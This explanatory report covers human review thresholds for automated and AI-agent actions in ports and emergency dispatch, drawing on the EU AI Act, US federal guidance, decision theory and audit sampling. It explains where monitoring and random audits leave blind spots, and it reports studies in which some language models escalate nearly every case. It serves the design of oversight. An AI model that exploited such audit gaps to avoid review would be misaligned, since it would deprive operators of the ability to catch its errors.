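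These clauses suggest different answers for yard-planning software. A vendor would describe the software as a way to save crane moves, which suggests that the exclusion applies. But people could die if it put oxidiser next to fuel, which suggests that the override applies. For most ports, this conflict doesn't matter under point 2, since ports aren't on its list. It could matter a great deal for similar software in a water or gas network.

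In the Commission's examples, classification often depends on whether software acts or only advises. A system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights is in scope, while one that analyses traffic without triggering changes is not. Some of the electricity examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it is meant to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, but not if it is meant to let a human operator check the anomalies.

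A similar difficulty affects the Commission's example of software that warns a control centre about a coming power cut. The Commission places the software outside the high-risk class because it is one precaution among several, and adds that a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. That reasoning applies less well to a missed power cut than to a false alarm, because the operator sees no warning and has nothing to review.

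The Act's main requirements don't apply directly to AI in cranes and other port machines, because the Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to a different part of the Act. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, the exact logging and oversight requirements for an AI safety component on a crane will remain unsettled.

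The Commission's examples all come from guidance that was still a draft when consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

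### Exemptions for narrow tasks

Even a system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk label. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. activeMind.legal, a legal consultancy's site, lists the four conditions, any one of which can qualify a system:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
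- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes the first judgement about whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, and that judgement can be wrong for the same reason as an operator's low-impact label. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. In a dispatch centre, that could describe software that fills in an address field from a caller's words. If the software records "Mill Lane" as "Hill Lane", the ambulance goes to the wrong street. A regulator could argue that such software materially influences the outcome and so doesn't qualify.

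The Commission's draft seems to narrow this exemption for agents. According to Freshfields, the draft assesses a system as a whole when its actions interconnect, and excludes only components that are genuinely separable, strictly procedural or preparatory, and make no contribution to the high-risk purpose. A provider couldn't easily avoid the high-risk label for a dispatch agent by describing its work as ten small clerical steps. This approach to classification addresses the harmful sequences of actions that thresholds on single actions miss.

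A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment. The Omnibus kept these duties but cut two items from the registration form, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders can therefore see that a provider claimed the exemption, but not its full reasoning.

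Yard-planning software needs no such entry because it was never on the list, so its provider has no exemption to claim. Where an entry exists, it records how the provider classified the system before release but doesn't include an error rate from use.

### What high-risk status requires

Four articles of the AI Act cover logs and oversight for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did not change their wording. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

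Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people should be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates.

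None of these articles requires a person to approve every action or to review a fixed share of them afterwards. The Act does require two people to verify certain biometric identifications, but it has no similar requirement for dispatch. An ambulance service could comply while its software closed thousands of duplicate calls that nobody examined, provided that trained staff could intervene and the service monitored the system properly. What counts as proper monitoring is debatable, but a service that never checked a closed call would struggle to show that it knew how well the software worked.

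The logging duty is still valuable because it gives auditors records to sample. But if the service keeps those records for only six months, auditors may miss a gradual problem, such as a model slowly getting worse at recognising strokes.

The Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can keep selling units of the same unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A public ambulance service that installs dispatch software in 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to comply, while a private operator could use an unchanged system indefinitely without complying.

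### The "high-impact" test in US federal agencies

The nearest US equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies in their own use of AI, so it covers a customs agency's model for scoring containers but not a private terminal's planning software.

An AI use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, though an agency can document why a particular use is not. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight.

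The result of this test depends largely on what counts as a "principal basis." Suppose a model ranks containers and an officer opens the top fifty. The ranking plainly affects which containers are opened and which are left shut, but no officer makes a visible decision about the ones left shut. An agency that looks only at recorded decisions could conclude that outcomes depend mainly on its officers rather than the model, and miss the containers that left the port because of a low score.

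An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more required practices for a specific use. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground could plausibly apply to emergency response, where waiting for approval delays help. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary.

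Agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses. An inventory can show that an agency labels a use high-impact, but each entry describes the use as a whole rather than its individual actions. Even a complete inventory would not show what share of low-scored containers should have been inspected.

### Which incidents reach official records

Reporting laws could in theory make up for some of this by capturing errors that operators' own reviews miss, but they cover only the large ones.

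The EU's NIS2 directive on cyber-security requires port managing bodies, among many other organisations, to report any "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. They can choose to report smaller incidents and near misses.

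The threshold depends on the type of event as well as its size. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that depend on network and information systems. A hacked terminal operating system clearly counts, but it's doubtful that an agent working normally compromises data or services when it puts a container in the wrong slot.

The AI Act has its own definition of a "serious incident", which the Omnibus did not change. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents. If an ambulance arrived four minutes late because software ranked the call too low, the delay would qualify only if someone connected it to serious harm.

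A Coast Guard rule that took effect in July 2025 already requires US port facilities to report cyber incidents that lead, or could reasonably lead, to outcomes such as a substantial loss of a system's availability or a significant effect on the facility's ability to do business. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will apply more widely. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

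All these thresholds apply to one incident at a time, so they work poorly when one error causes many small incidents. If a faulty conversion spoils one pallet of fruit in each of 300 containers, the total loss may be large, but each customer has only a small claim. Unless somebody connects the claims, no incident looks big enough to report.

A 2024 EU implementing regulation under NIS2 requires cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital businesses to treat minor incidents as one significant incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the threshold for financial loss. The rule doesn't cover ports or dispatch centres. Where it does apply, someone still has to examine the minor incidents closely enough to see that they share a cause.

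## Where theory places the threshold

Laws and official guidance leave most operators to choose their own escalation thresholds. They can use decision theory to set a threshold by comparing the loss a review is likely to prevent with the cost of the review. This method works the same way for rule-based software, machine-learning models and AI agents.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action, and *c* the cost of one review, including delay. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With prior approval, the operator pays *c* and still suffers the loss if the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it. Review is therefore cheaper when

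*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that an average review prevents.

Waiting can make up much of *c*. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model of agents with limited access to a person, assigns a cost to each answer and a further cost to each period spent waiting. If the person has a probability *a* of becoming free in any period, the average wait is 1/*a* periods. Suppose an answer takes $2 of the duty officer's time, each minute of waiting costs $1, and at noon she has a one-in-three chance of becoming free in any minute. A review then costs $5 on average. If the chance falls to one in thirty at night, the average rises to $32, and some actions that were worth reviewing at noon no longer are.

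The rule also assumes that reviewers never block a correct action. If they block a share *f* of correct actions, with a loss of *F* each time, the operator should subtract (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* from the left side. *F* might be a few dollars for a yard move or a patient's life for an ambulance.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior AI agent that can hand its work to a senior one. Once the junior has no more work to do, it should hand over if the senior's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of handing over divided by the loss. It should therefore never hand over to a senior that is no more reliable than itself, however low the cost. If the senior keeps everything the junior got right and corrects a share *d* of its errors, the gap between their chances is *p* × *d*, which gives the cost rule again.

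Negligence law uses a related comparison. Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* summarises a US case about a barge that came loose and sank in 1944 while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. Liability depended on whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of injury multiplied by the size of the injury. The formula has no separate term for *d*, the chance that the precaution would have worked.

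### From reading machines to AI agents

The cost rule comes from research on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting a case instead of guessing.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of *c* to a rejection. The machine should answer only if the probability of its best answer is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it answers whenever that probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. This is the cost rule with an error loss of 1 and a reviewer who never misses an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the loss from rejection vary from case to case, as it would for a duty officer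 who is busier on some days than others.

Researchers later began training the predictor and the handover rule together, an approach called learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as the foundations of this approach. Training the two together lets a model account for which cases the human handles better, a factor Chow's rule leaves out.

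*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies Chow's reasoning to language models. It proves that a model with accurate estimates of its own reliability should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. The paper also proves that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence in the model's estimates raises the expected cost.

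They then tested eight language models on hotel bookings, loan applications, offensive comments and film preferences. Each model received a case and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on such cases, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from about 53% to more than 100%. A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not predict this threshold.

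When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that an error cost four times as much as a review, and let it reason at length, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 62% to 79%. Further training on worked cost calculations raised the share to nearly 100%. It fell to about 84% when they removed the statement of accuracy, because the trained model could do the arithmetic but still relied on being given *p*.

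Estimating *p* is difficult because an operator usually learns whether an action was right only by reviewing it. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case will stop sending those cases to experts, and so lose the feedback that would have corrected the estimate. Their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back, so it sends unfamiliar kinds of case to a person more often.

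### The terminal example in numbers

Suppose the imagined terminal makes 10,000 automated actions a day. All figures in this example are invented. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong actions they see, so *d* is 0.8, and each review costs $5.

| Action | Number a day | Share wrong | Loss if wrong | Loss prevented per review | Error rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard-slot change | 9,000 | 0.2% | $200 | $0.32 | 3.1% |
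| Temperature change | 800 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $80 | 0.03% |
| Dangerous-goods release | 200 | 1% | $500,000 | $4,000 | 0.001% |

Under the rule, a person reviews every temperature change and dangerous-goods release, but no slot changes. Reviewing all the slot changes would cost $45,000 a day and save $2,880. The managers had been sending only dangerous goods for review, so the rule would add 800 files a day to the queue.

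Without review, the expected loss from dangerous goods is $1 million a day, far more than a real terminal could bear. But even if the error rate were a hundred times lower, reviewing a release would still save $40 on average and cost $5.

With this threshold, reviewers see six of the day's 24 wrong actions and catch 4.8 of them on average, which is 80% of the wrong actions they review but only 20% of all wrong actions. They still prevent about 80% of the total expected loss, because the other 18 wrong actions are slot changes that cost only $3,600 in total. A low catch rate across all actions can therefore be sensible, provided the $200 estimate is right and the errors occur independently.

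### When one fault makes every action wrong

Factory inspectors have used a similar rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on factory statistics, explains the version in W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. The break-even defect rate is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage from a defect. A factory should inspect nothing if its share of defective parts is below that rate and everything if it is above. One television maker in the book spent $0.30 testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair, so its break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of its circuits were faulty, and testing all 60 circuits in each set wasted $17.76.

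Deming's rule applies only if the supplier's process is stable. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the process is in statistical control. Software that changes overnight may not meet that condition.

Suppose a faulty update makes all 9,000 of the terminal's slot changes wrong for a day. At $200 each, the loss is $1.8 million instead of the expected $3,600. The cost rule can't distinguish this common-cause error from ordinary mistakes because it uses only the long-run average error rate. A rate of 0.2% could mean 18 wrong moves every day, or none for 499 days and 9,000 on the next. Under the rule, slot changes go unreviewed in both cases.

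Yet a little review would be worth much more in the second case. Suppose the terminal works around the clock and a planner checks 20 slot changes a day at even intervals, for $100 a day. If each check has an independent 80% chance of catching a wrong move, the planner finds the fault after about 54 minutes on average. By then the software has made about 340 wrong moves, costing $68,000. Over 500 days, the checks cost $50,000 and prevent about $1.7 million in losses. They would prevent much less if every check had the same blind spot, as in the Fahrenheit mix-up.

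Even $1.8 million may be too low. The $200 estimate assumes a crane can move the container again, but with 9,000 containers in the wrong places, the cranes couldn't keep up and ships would leave late.

Operators could also tighten review after finding an error. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, describes a supplier with three defective parts in its first million. One more defect is strong evidence that something in the supplier's process has changed, so the post recommends inspecting every part until the problem is fixed. The terminal expects 18 wrong slot changes a day, so a single one would be weak evidence that anything had changed. Sixty in one day would be a good reason to review everything until someone found the cause.

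### Losses that build up across actions

Small actions can also combine into a large loss without any of them being wrong. Suppose the yard-planning software keeps choosing slots near the gate because they save crane travel. Each choice is sensible on its own, so its *p* is zero. After 300 of them, the area is full, trucks can't get through and a ship leaves late at a cost of $150,000. A perfect reviewer who saw one choice at a time would approve all 300, so lowering the threshold would add $1,500 in review costs without preventing the delay.

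With AI agents, one action can also make later ones worse. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that in long-range planning early errors compound over every later step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to the cost calculation. Let *a* now be the share of actions that go unreviewed, *h* the expected harm from one of them before errors spread, and *β* the strength of the spread. If reviewers catch everything, the average cost per action is

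(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*)

If *β* is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing, as with Deming's rule. If errors spread, reviewing only some low-stakes actions can be cheapest. In one example from the book, the initial harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

For the terminal's slot changes, *h* is $0.40 and *c* is $5, so some review becomes worthwhile once *β* passes 5.75. At that point, an unreviewed slot change causes $2.70 of harm on average, well below the cost of reviewing it. Review is still worthwhile because each unreviewed action also makes the others more harmful, so an operator who compared only average harm with the review cost would start reviewing too late. The book's parameters are illustrative, however, and a real terminal would struggle to measure *β*.

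The classifier's estimate of *L* can also be wrong because it assesses each action without its surroundings. Suppose one wrong slot change in 10,000 puts oxidiser next to fuel and causes a $50 million explosion. The average loss from a wrong slot change is then about $5,200 instead of $200. A review prevents $8.32 in losses on average, which is more than its $5 cost, so the rule would send all 9,000 slot changes to a person. But with 18 wrong slot changes a day, such an explosion would happen only about once in eighteen months. A manager who estimated *L* from one year's records would have about an even chance of finding no explosion and putting *L* at about $200.

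If the classifier had information about neighbouring containers, it could escalate only moves that put hazardous cargo next to something incompatible, which would take less work than reviewing every slot change. Risk scores need the same information. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) multiplies potential impact by 1 minus confidence to get a risk score, then adds a separate ceiling on impact. Neither the score nor the ceiling would flag the oxidiser if the software underestimated the impact. Sarker tested the framework only on synthetic decisions.

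### Cumulative limits and their costs

A cumulative limit addresses some of these problems by counting actions together. It can cap daily spending, the number of containers in one area, or the number of actions the software may take before someone checks a few of them. In the congested gate example, a limit of 200 containers near the gate would send the next slot change to a planner, even though that change looked harmless.

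The limit has to apply to the right quantity, which here is the number of changes the software makes between checks. A cap of 10,000 slot changes a day would not reduce the loss from the faulty update, because the software would make its usual 9,000 changes and get all of them wrong. The terminal could instead pause the software after every 1,000 changes while a planner checked several. If the planner always recognised the fault, the loss would be at most $200,000 instead of $1.8 million.

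Those pauses cost money on ordinary days too. If the faulty update happens once in 500 days, limiting the loss saves $3,200 a day on average. With nine pauses a day, the limit is worthwhile only if each pause costs less than about $355. A check of a few files might cost $25, but stopping the cranes for ten minutes could easily cost thousands. The terminal might do better to let the cranes continue during the check and accept a few more wrong moves.

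Limits on volume, like anomaly scores, tend to send planners the most files after a storm, when planners are already busy. If managers routinely raise the limit on such days, it no longer protects the port when a fault is hardest to notice. At an emergency dispatch centre, the limit would have to alert a supervisor without stopping dispatch.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, apply cumulative limits to whole business processes. Their protocol for banks scores a job on four kinds of risk. Each score has a limit of 0.70, and the weighted average must be below 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on all four passes each separate test but fails the combined one. Managers also receive a warning when automated tasks take up at least 80% of the working time in a process. The researchers set the weights and limits using their own judgement and tried the protocol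 on stylised job profiles.

That warning doesn't appear if regulation requires a human at any step in the process, which would be a weakness at a port. If the terminal treated all its cargo handling as one process, and the law required the duty officer to approve dangerous goods, there would be no warning about the thousands of yard moves she never sees.

### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule treats each review separately, as if the operator could always buy another for $5. But a duty officer has limited time in a shift, and each file she receives delays the ones behind it.

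*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models this problem for online posts. The software classifies each post, decides whether to queue it for human review, and chooses which queued post reviewers see next. Saketos and colleagues calculate how the threshold should change as such a queue grows. Their calculation accounts for the expert's time and the extra wait that deferring a case causes for later ones. When the backlog is long, the system should defer only cases it is more likely to get wrong.

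The total penalty for delay can rise faster than the length of the queue. If experts complete at most one case per period, with probability *μ*, and each waiting case adds a penalty of *w* per period, the total penalty while clearing a queue of *b* cases averages *wb*(*b* + 1)/(2*μ*). Doubling the queue from 10 cases to 20 raises that total almost fourfold. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could clear each case before the next round, but a large difference when they could not.

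Both models assume that reviewers are always right, however long the queue. In the cost rule, this means congestion raises *c* but leaves *d* at 1. A hurried reviewer may also miss more errors, in which case lowering the threshold could reduce the number caught.

Suppose the terminal's reviewers have just enough time to examine the 1,000 temperature changes and dangerous-goods releases properly. They see six wrong actions a day and catch 4.8. A manager then lowers the threshold to include 1,000 slot changes, two of which are wrong, but hires no more reviewers. The reviewers now have half as long for each action, and their catch rate, *d*, falls from 0.8 to 0.5. They see eight wrong actions a day and catch four. These figures are invented too, and only experiments with real reviewers can show how quickly *d* falls.

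The financial result is worse. The loss prevented each day drops from $864,000 to about $540,000, because reviewers spend less time on dangerous goods and more on misplaced furniture. The longer queue catches more errors than the original one only if *d* stays above 0.6, and it prevents more loss only if *d* stays almost exactly at 0.8, because the two extra wrong actions account for only $400 of loss in total.

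If the terminal can't hire more reviewers, it should rank the files by the loss that each minute of review prevents. With time for only 500 equally long reviews, it would examine all 200 dangerous-goods releases and 300 of the temperature changes. Adding a slot change would displace a temperature review worth $80 to prevent $0.32 of loss. If the manager still wants people to check slot changes, a separate reviewer with their own queue could do it without taking time from dangerous-goods reviews.

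## What an audit can and cannot learn about unreviewed actions

The cost rule leaves the imagined terminal's 9,000 daily slot changes unreviewed because each mistake costs little and the example assumes that only 0.2% of the changes are wrong. A real terminal would have to measure that error rate, and it couldn't do so from its review records, which cover only temperature changes and dangerous-goods releases.

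### Errors where nobody looked

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as whether an action was right. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company on using machine learning for small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right, but when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

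At the terminal, reviewers catch 80% of the wrong actions they see but only 20% of all wrong actions, because 18 of the day's 24 wrong actions are slot changes that nobody reviews. The review log leaves out those slot changes, so the 20% can't be calculated from it. The log alone isn't enough to calculate the 80% either, because a wrong release that the duty officer approves looks like a correct one. For the 80%, the terminal would also have to put seeded errors in her queue or have someone re-examine her approvals.

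If errors in slot changes became ten times as common, the catch rate over all actions would fall from 20% to under 3%, but the log would not change. Without assumptions about slot changes, a manager could conclude only that between none and all of the 9,000 were wrong, which would put the overall catch rate between 0.05% and 80%.

Slot changes are easier to investigate than refused loans. A misplaced container is in the wrong slot whether or not anyone looks, so a planner can check before it leaves. Medicine has a similar problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to Begg and Greenes (1983). If only some patients get the definitive examination for a disease, estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be biased. The other patients still either have the disease or don't, and a doctor could find out by examining them.

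Refused releases are more like refused loans, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had been approved. Suppose a terminal wants to know whether an AI agent could release dangerous goods without the duty officer. Last month the officer refused 60 of 6,000 releases, and the agent, run on the same files, would have approved 25 of those 60. Any of the 25 might have caused harm, so the agent's total number of harmful releases is uncertain by up to 25. D'Amour, explaining results by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that this uncertainty grows in proportion to the share of cases that the person refused and the software would have approved. Randomly assigning files to two different human review procedures can reduce the uncertainty, but some usually remains.

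Statistical corrections can make up for uneven checking but not for no checking at all. Many give extra weight to the kinds of case that people rarely check, which works only if every case had some chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear to the experts that they never get a label. Such corrections cannot work for the terminal's slot changes, which have no chance of being checked.

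Unrecorded reasons can also mislead an audit. Suppose the duty officer refuses a release because the driver seemed confused about his load, but doesn't write that down. An auditor who compares her refusals with the agent's approvals will treat two cases as alike when they weren't. Here, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for how well an algorithm would perform. It gets a single figure by assuming that the recorded facts explain which cases got a label and that every kind of case had a chance of getting one.

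Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between decision-makers to deal partly with the problem of unrecorded reasons. Their method, contraction, starts with the most lenient decision-maker, whose decisions leave the most outcomes to observe, and estimates how a model would have performed if it had been stricter in some of those cases. Contraction can't help with the terminal's slot changes, because every duty officer follows the same rule and none of them opens a slot change for review.

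### How retraining carries the blind spot forward

Suppose the terminal trains a machine-learning model to choose which actions people should review. The training data mark an action as wrong only if a reviewer corrected it, so all 9,000 of a day's slot changes count as right, including the 18 wrong ones. The model therefore scores their risk of error close to zero. No slot change reaches a reviewer, and next month's training data again count the wrong ones as right.

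Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed such a loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, an urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, the only police officer goes to the district that matches a ball drawn at random. If she finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, she eventually goes to B practically every day. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of her days between the districts is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

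Another simulation covered two districts of Oakland, California, using estimated rates of drug use. A split that matched those rates would have sent 56.7% of the police to the busier district, but under the urn model, all of them eventually went there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Customer complaints might do the same for refrigerated containers, since someone will notice warm fruit, but they would reveal little about slot changes because customers rarely know which yard slot their container was in.

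A terminal could create this loop without any machine learning. If its auditors spent most of their time in the yard blocks where they found errors last month, they would find most of this month's errors there too.

The remedy is to weight each discovery by 1 divided by the chance that the officer was there. If she spends 90% of her days in A and 10% in B, a crime she finds in B should count nine times as much as one in A. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding most of the records from A, and in their simulations the urn then settled close to the true rates. They assumed that officers find crimes at the rate crimes occur, which may not be true of real officers. The weight also can't be calculated for a place that nobody visits, because the chance of a visit is zero.

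*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that keeps retraining its model on the loans it has accepted. About 1.4% of the loans the model would choose went bad when it was evaluated only on accepted loans, compared with about 21% on a representative sample of applicants. Lending also offers a rare test with real data, because one lender approved some loans at random.

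With the real data, Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine ways of compensating for the missing outcomes during training. The best lowered the rate of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. The worst, which counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter, raised it to 31.4%. The terminal makes the opposite assumption when it counts every unreviewed action as right. Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that lenders have more to gain from correcting how they evaluate a model than how they train it.

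The direction of the bias can differ between lending and ports. A lender sees the outcomes of the applicants it thought safest, so its records make applicants as a whole look safer than they are. The terminal's reviewers see the actions judged riskiest, so using the 0.6% error rate among those actions as an estimate would overstate errors in slot changes threefold. After a faulty software update, the same estimate could be far too low.

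### What a random sample can show

A random audit gives every slot change some chance of a check. Customs services that open a few containers at random use the same idea. If a share *p* of slot changes is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a planner checks 300 slot changes and finds no errors. If 1% of all slot changes were wrong, she would get a sample that clean only about 5% of the time, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Lowering it to 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 checks, or 50 hours of work at a minute each.

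A sample with no errors can easily make a system look more accurate than it is. At the terminal's actual error rate of 0.2%, a sample of 300 moves will contain no errors 55% of the time. The planner could truthfully report that she found no errors while 18 containers a day went to the wrong slot. If she had found a single error, the upper bound on the error rate would have risen to about 1.6%.

The number of checks an audit needs depends on what the terminal wants to decide. Under the cost rule, review isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below *c* / (*d* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *L* the loss from an error. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 × *d* × *L* / *c* checks without an error. That is 96 checks for slot changes, 9,600 for temperature changes and 240,000 for dangerous-goods releases. The last would take the terminal more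 than three years of releases without an error. A random audit can therefore justify not reviewing actions whose errors cost little, if the terminal has estimated that cost correctly, but it can hardly ever justify not reviewing actions whose errors are very expensive.

All these figures assume that the planner recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 80%, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%. Reid and colleagues suggest that managers measure the share of errors reviewers recognise by seeding errors, or by having someone examine past cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

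An audit can also run continuously to detect new faults. The table shows what happens if the planner checks 30 of the 9,000 slot changes every day and recognises every error.

| Share of slot changes that a fault makes wrong | Wrong moves a day | Chance that one day's sample includes one | Average wait until a sample includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 96% | 1 day |
| 1% | 90 | 26% | 4 days |
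| 0.2% | 18 | 6% | 17 days |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 0.3% | 11 months |

Sampling finds common-cause errors quickly but takes longer to find rare ones. A single error in a sample doesn't prove that something has broken, because ordinary mistakes will produce one about every 17 days. If the terminal waits for two errors in the same day's sample before raising an alarm, it will have a false alarm only about once in 600 days, and the planner will still have an 82% chance of detecting a 10% fault on its first day.

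The planner checks one slot change in 300, so on average about 300 wrong moves happen for each one she checks, however quickly the fault produces them. At $200 a move, those errors cost about $60,000, which a terminal might accept. Checking at this rate does not protect against a mistake that costs $50 million the first time it happens.

### Sampling by risk and by sequence

Stratified sampling divides actions into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. If 200 of the day's 9,000 slot changes involve hazardous cargo, the planner could check 20 of those and 10 of the other 8,800.

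If a fault misplaces 10% of the hazardous containers, it affects 20 of the 9,000 moves. An ordinary random sample of 30 would include one of those moves only about 6% of the time, but the stratified sample would include one 89% of the time. However, the stratified sample is a weaker check on the other containers. If a fault misplaces 10% of those, the chance that it appears in the day's sample falls from about 96% to 65%.

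To estimate the overall error rate, the planner has to count each check in the hazardous group as 10 moves and each check in the other group as 880, the weighting Ensign and colleagues recommend. She should also keep sampling the other group, because the software will put a container of oxidiser there if the shipper has declared it as furniture.

AI agents pose a different problem because the harm may depend on a combination of steps. Suppose an agent completes 500 jobs a day, each with 20 actions, and in one job it changes a hazard class and later releases the container. An auditor who draws 1% of all actions has a one-in-10,000 chance of drawing both steps. If she instead draws 1% of the jobs and reads each in full, she still reads 100 actions, but her chance of seeing both steps is one in 100.

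Reading whole jobs gives an auditor fewer independent checks than reading the same number of actions from separate jobs, because actions in one job often share the same inputs. If an auditor reads 300 actions from 15 jobs and finds no errors, the result counts as 15 clean jobs, and reporting it as 300 clean checks would greatly overstate the evidence. Fifteen clean jobs show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of jobs contain an error.

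### When someone tries to avoid the audit

The errors discussed so far don't depend on whether anyone is looking for them. But people who gain from breaking a rule consider the chance of an audit, and economists have studied how often to check on them.

Townsend (1979) analysed contracts in which one party knows how well a project has done and the other must pay for an inspection to find out. In his basic model, the best contract requires an inspection whenever the reported result is too low to cover an agreed payment. This rule is an escalation threshold set by a contract instead of by software. Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that random audits can do better than automatically checking every report of a certain kind. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir survey the related theory of inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break the rules.

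The basic calculation is short. Suppose a cheat gains *g* if nobody audits the action. If someone does, the cheat loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. With an audit probability of *q*, cheating is worth

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *P*

on average, which is negative when *q* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *P*).

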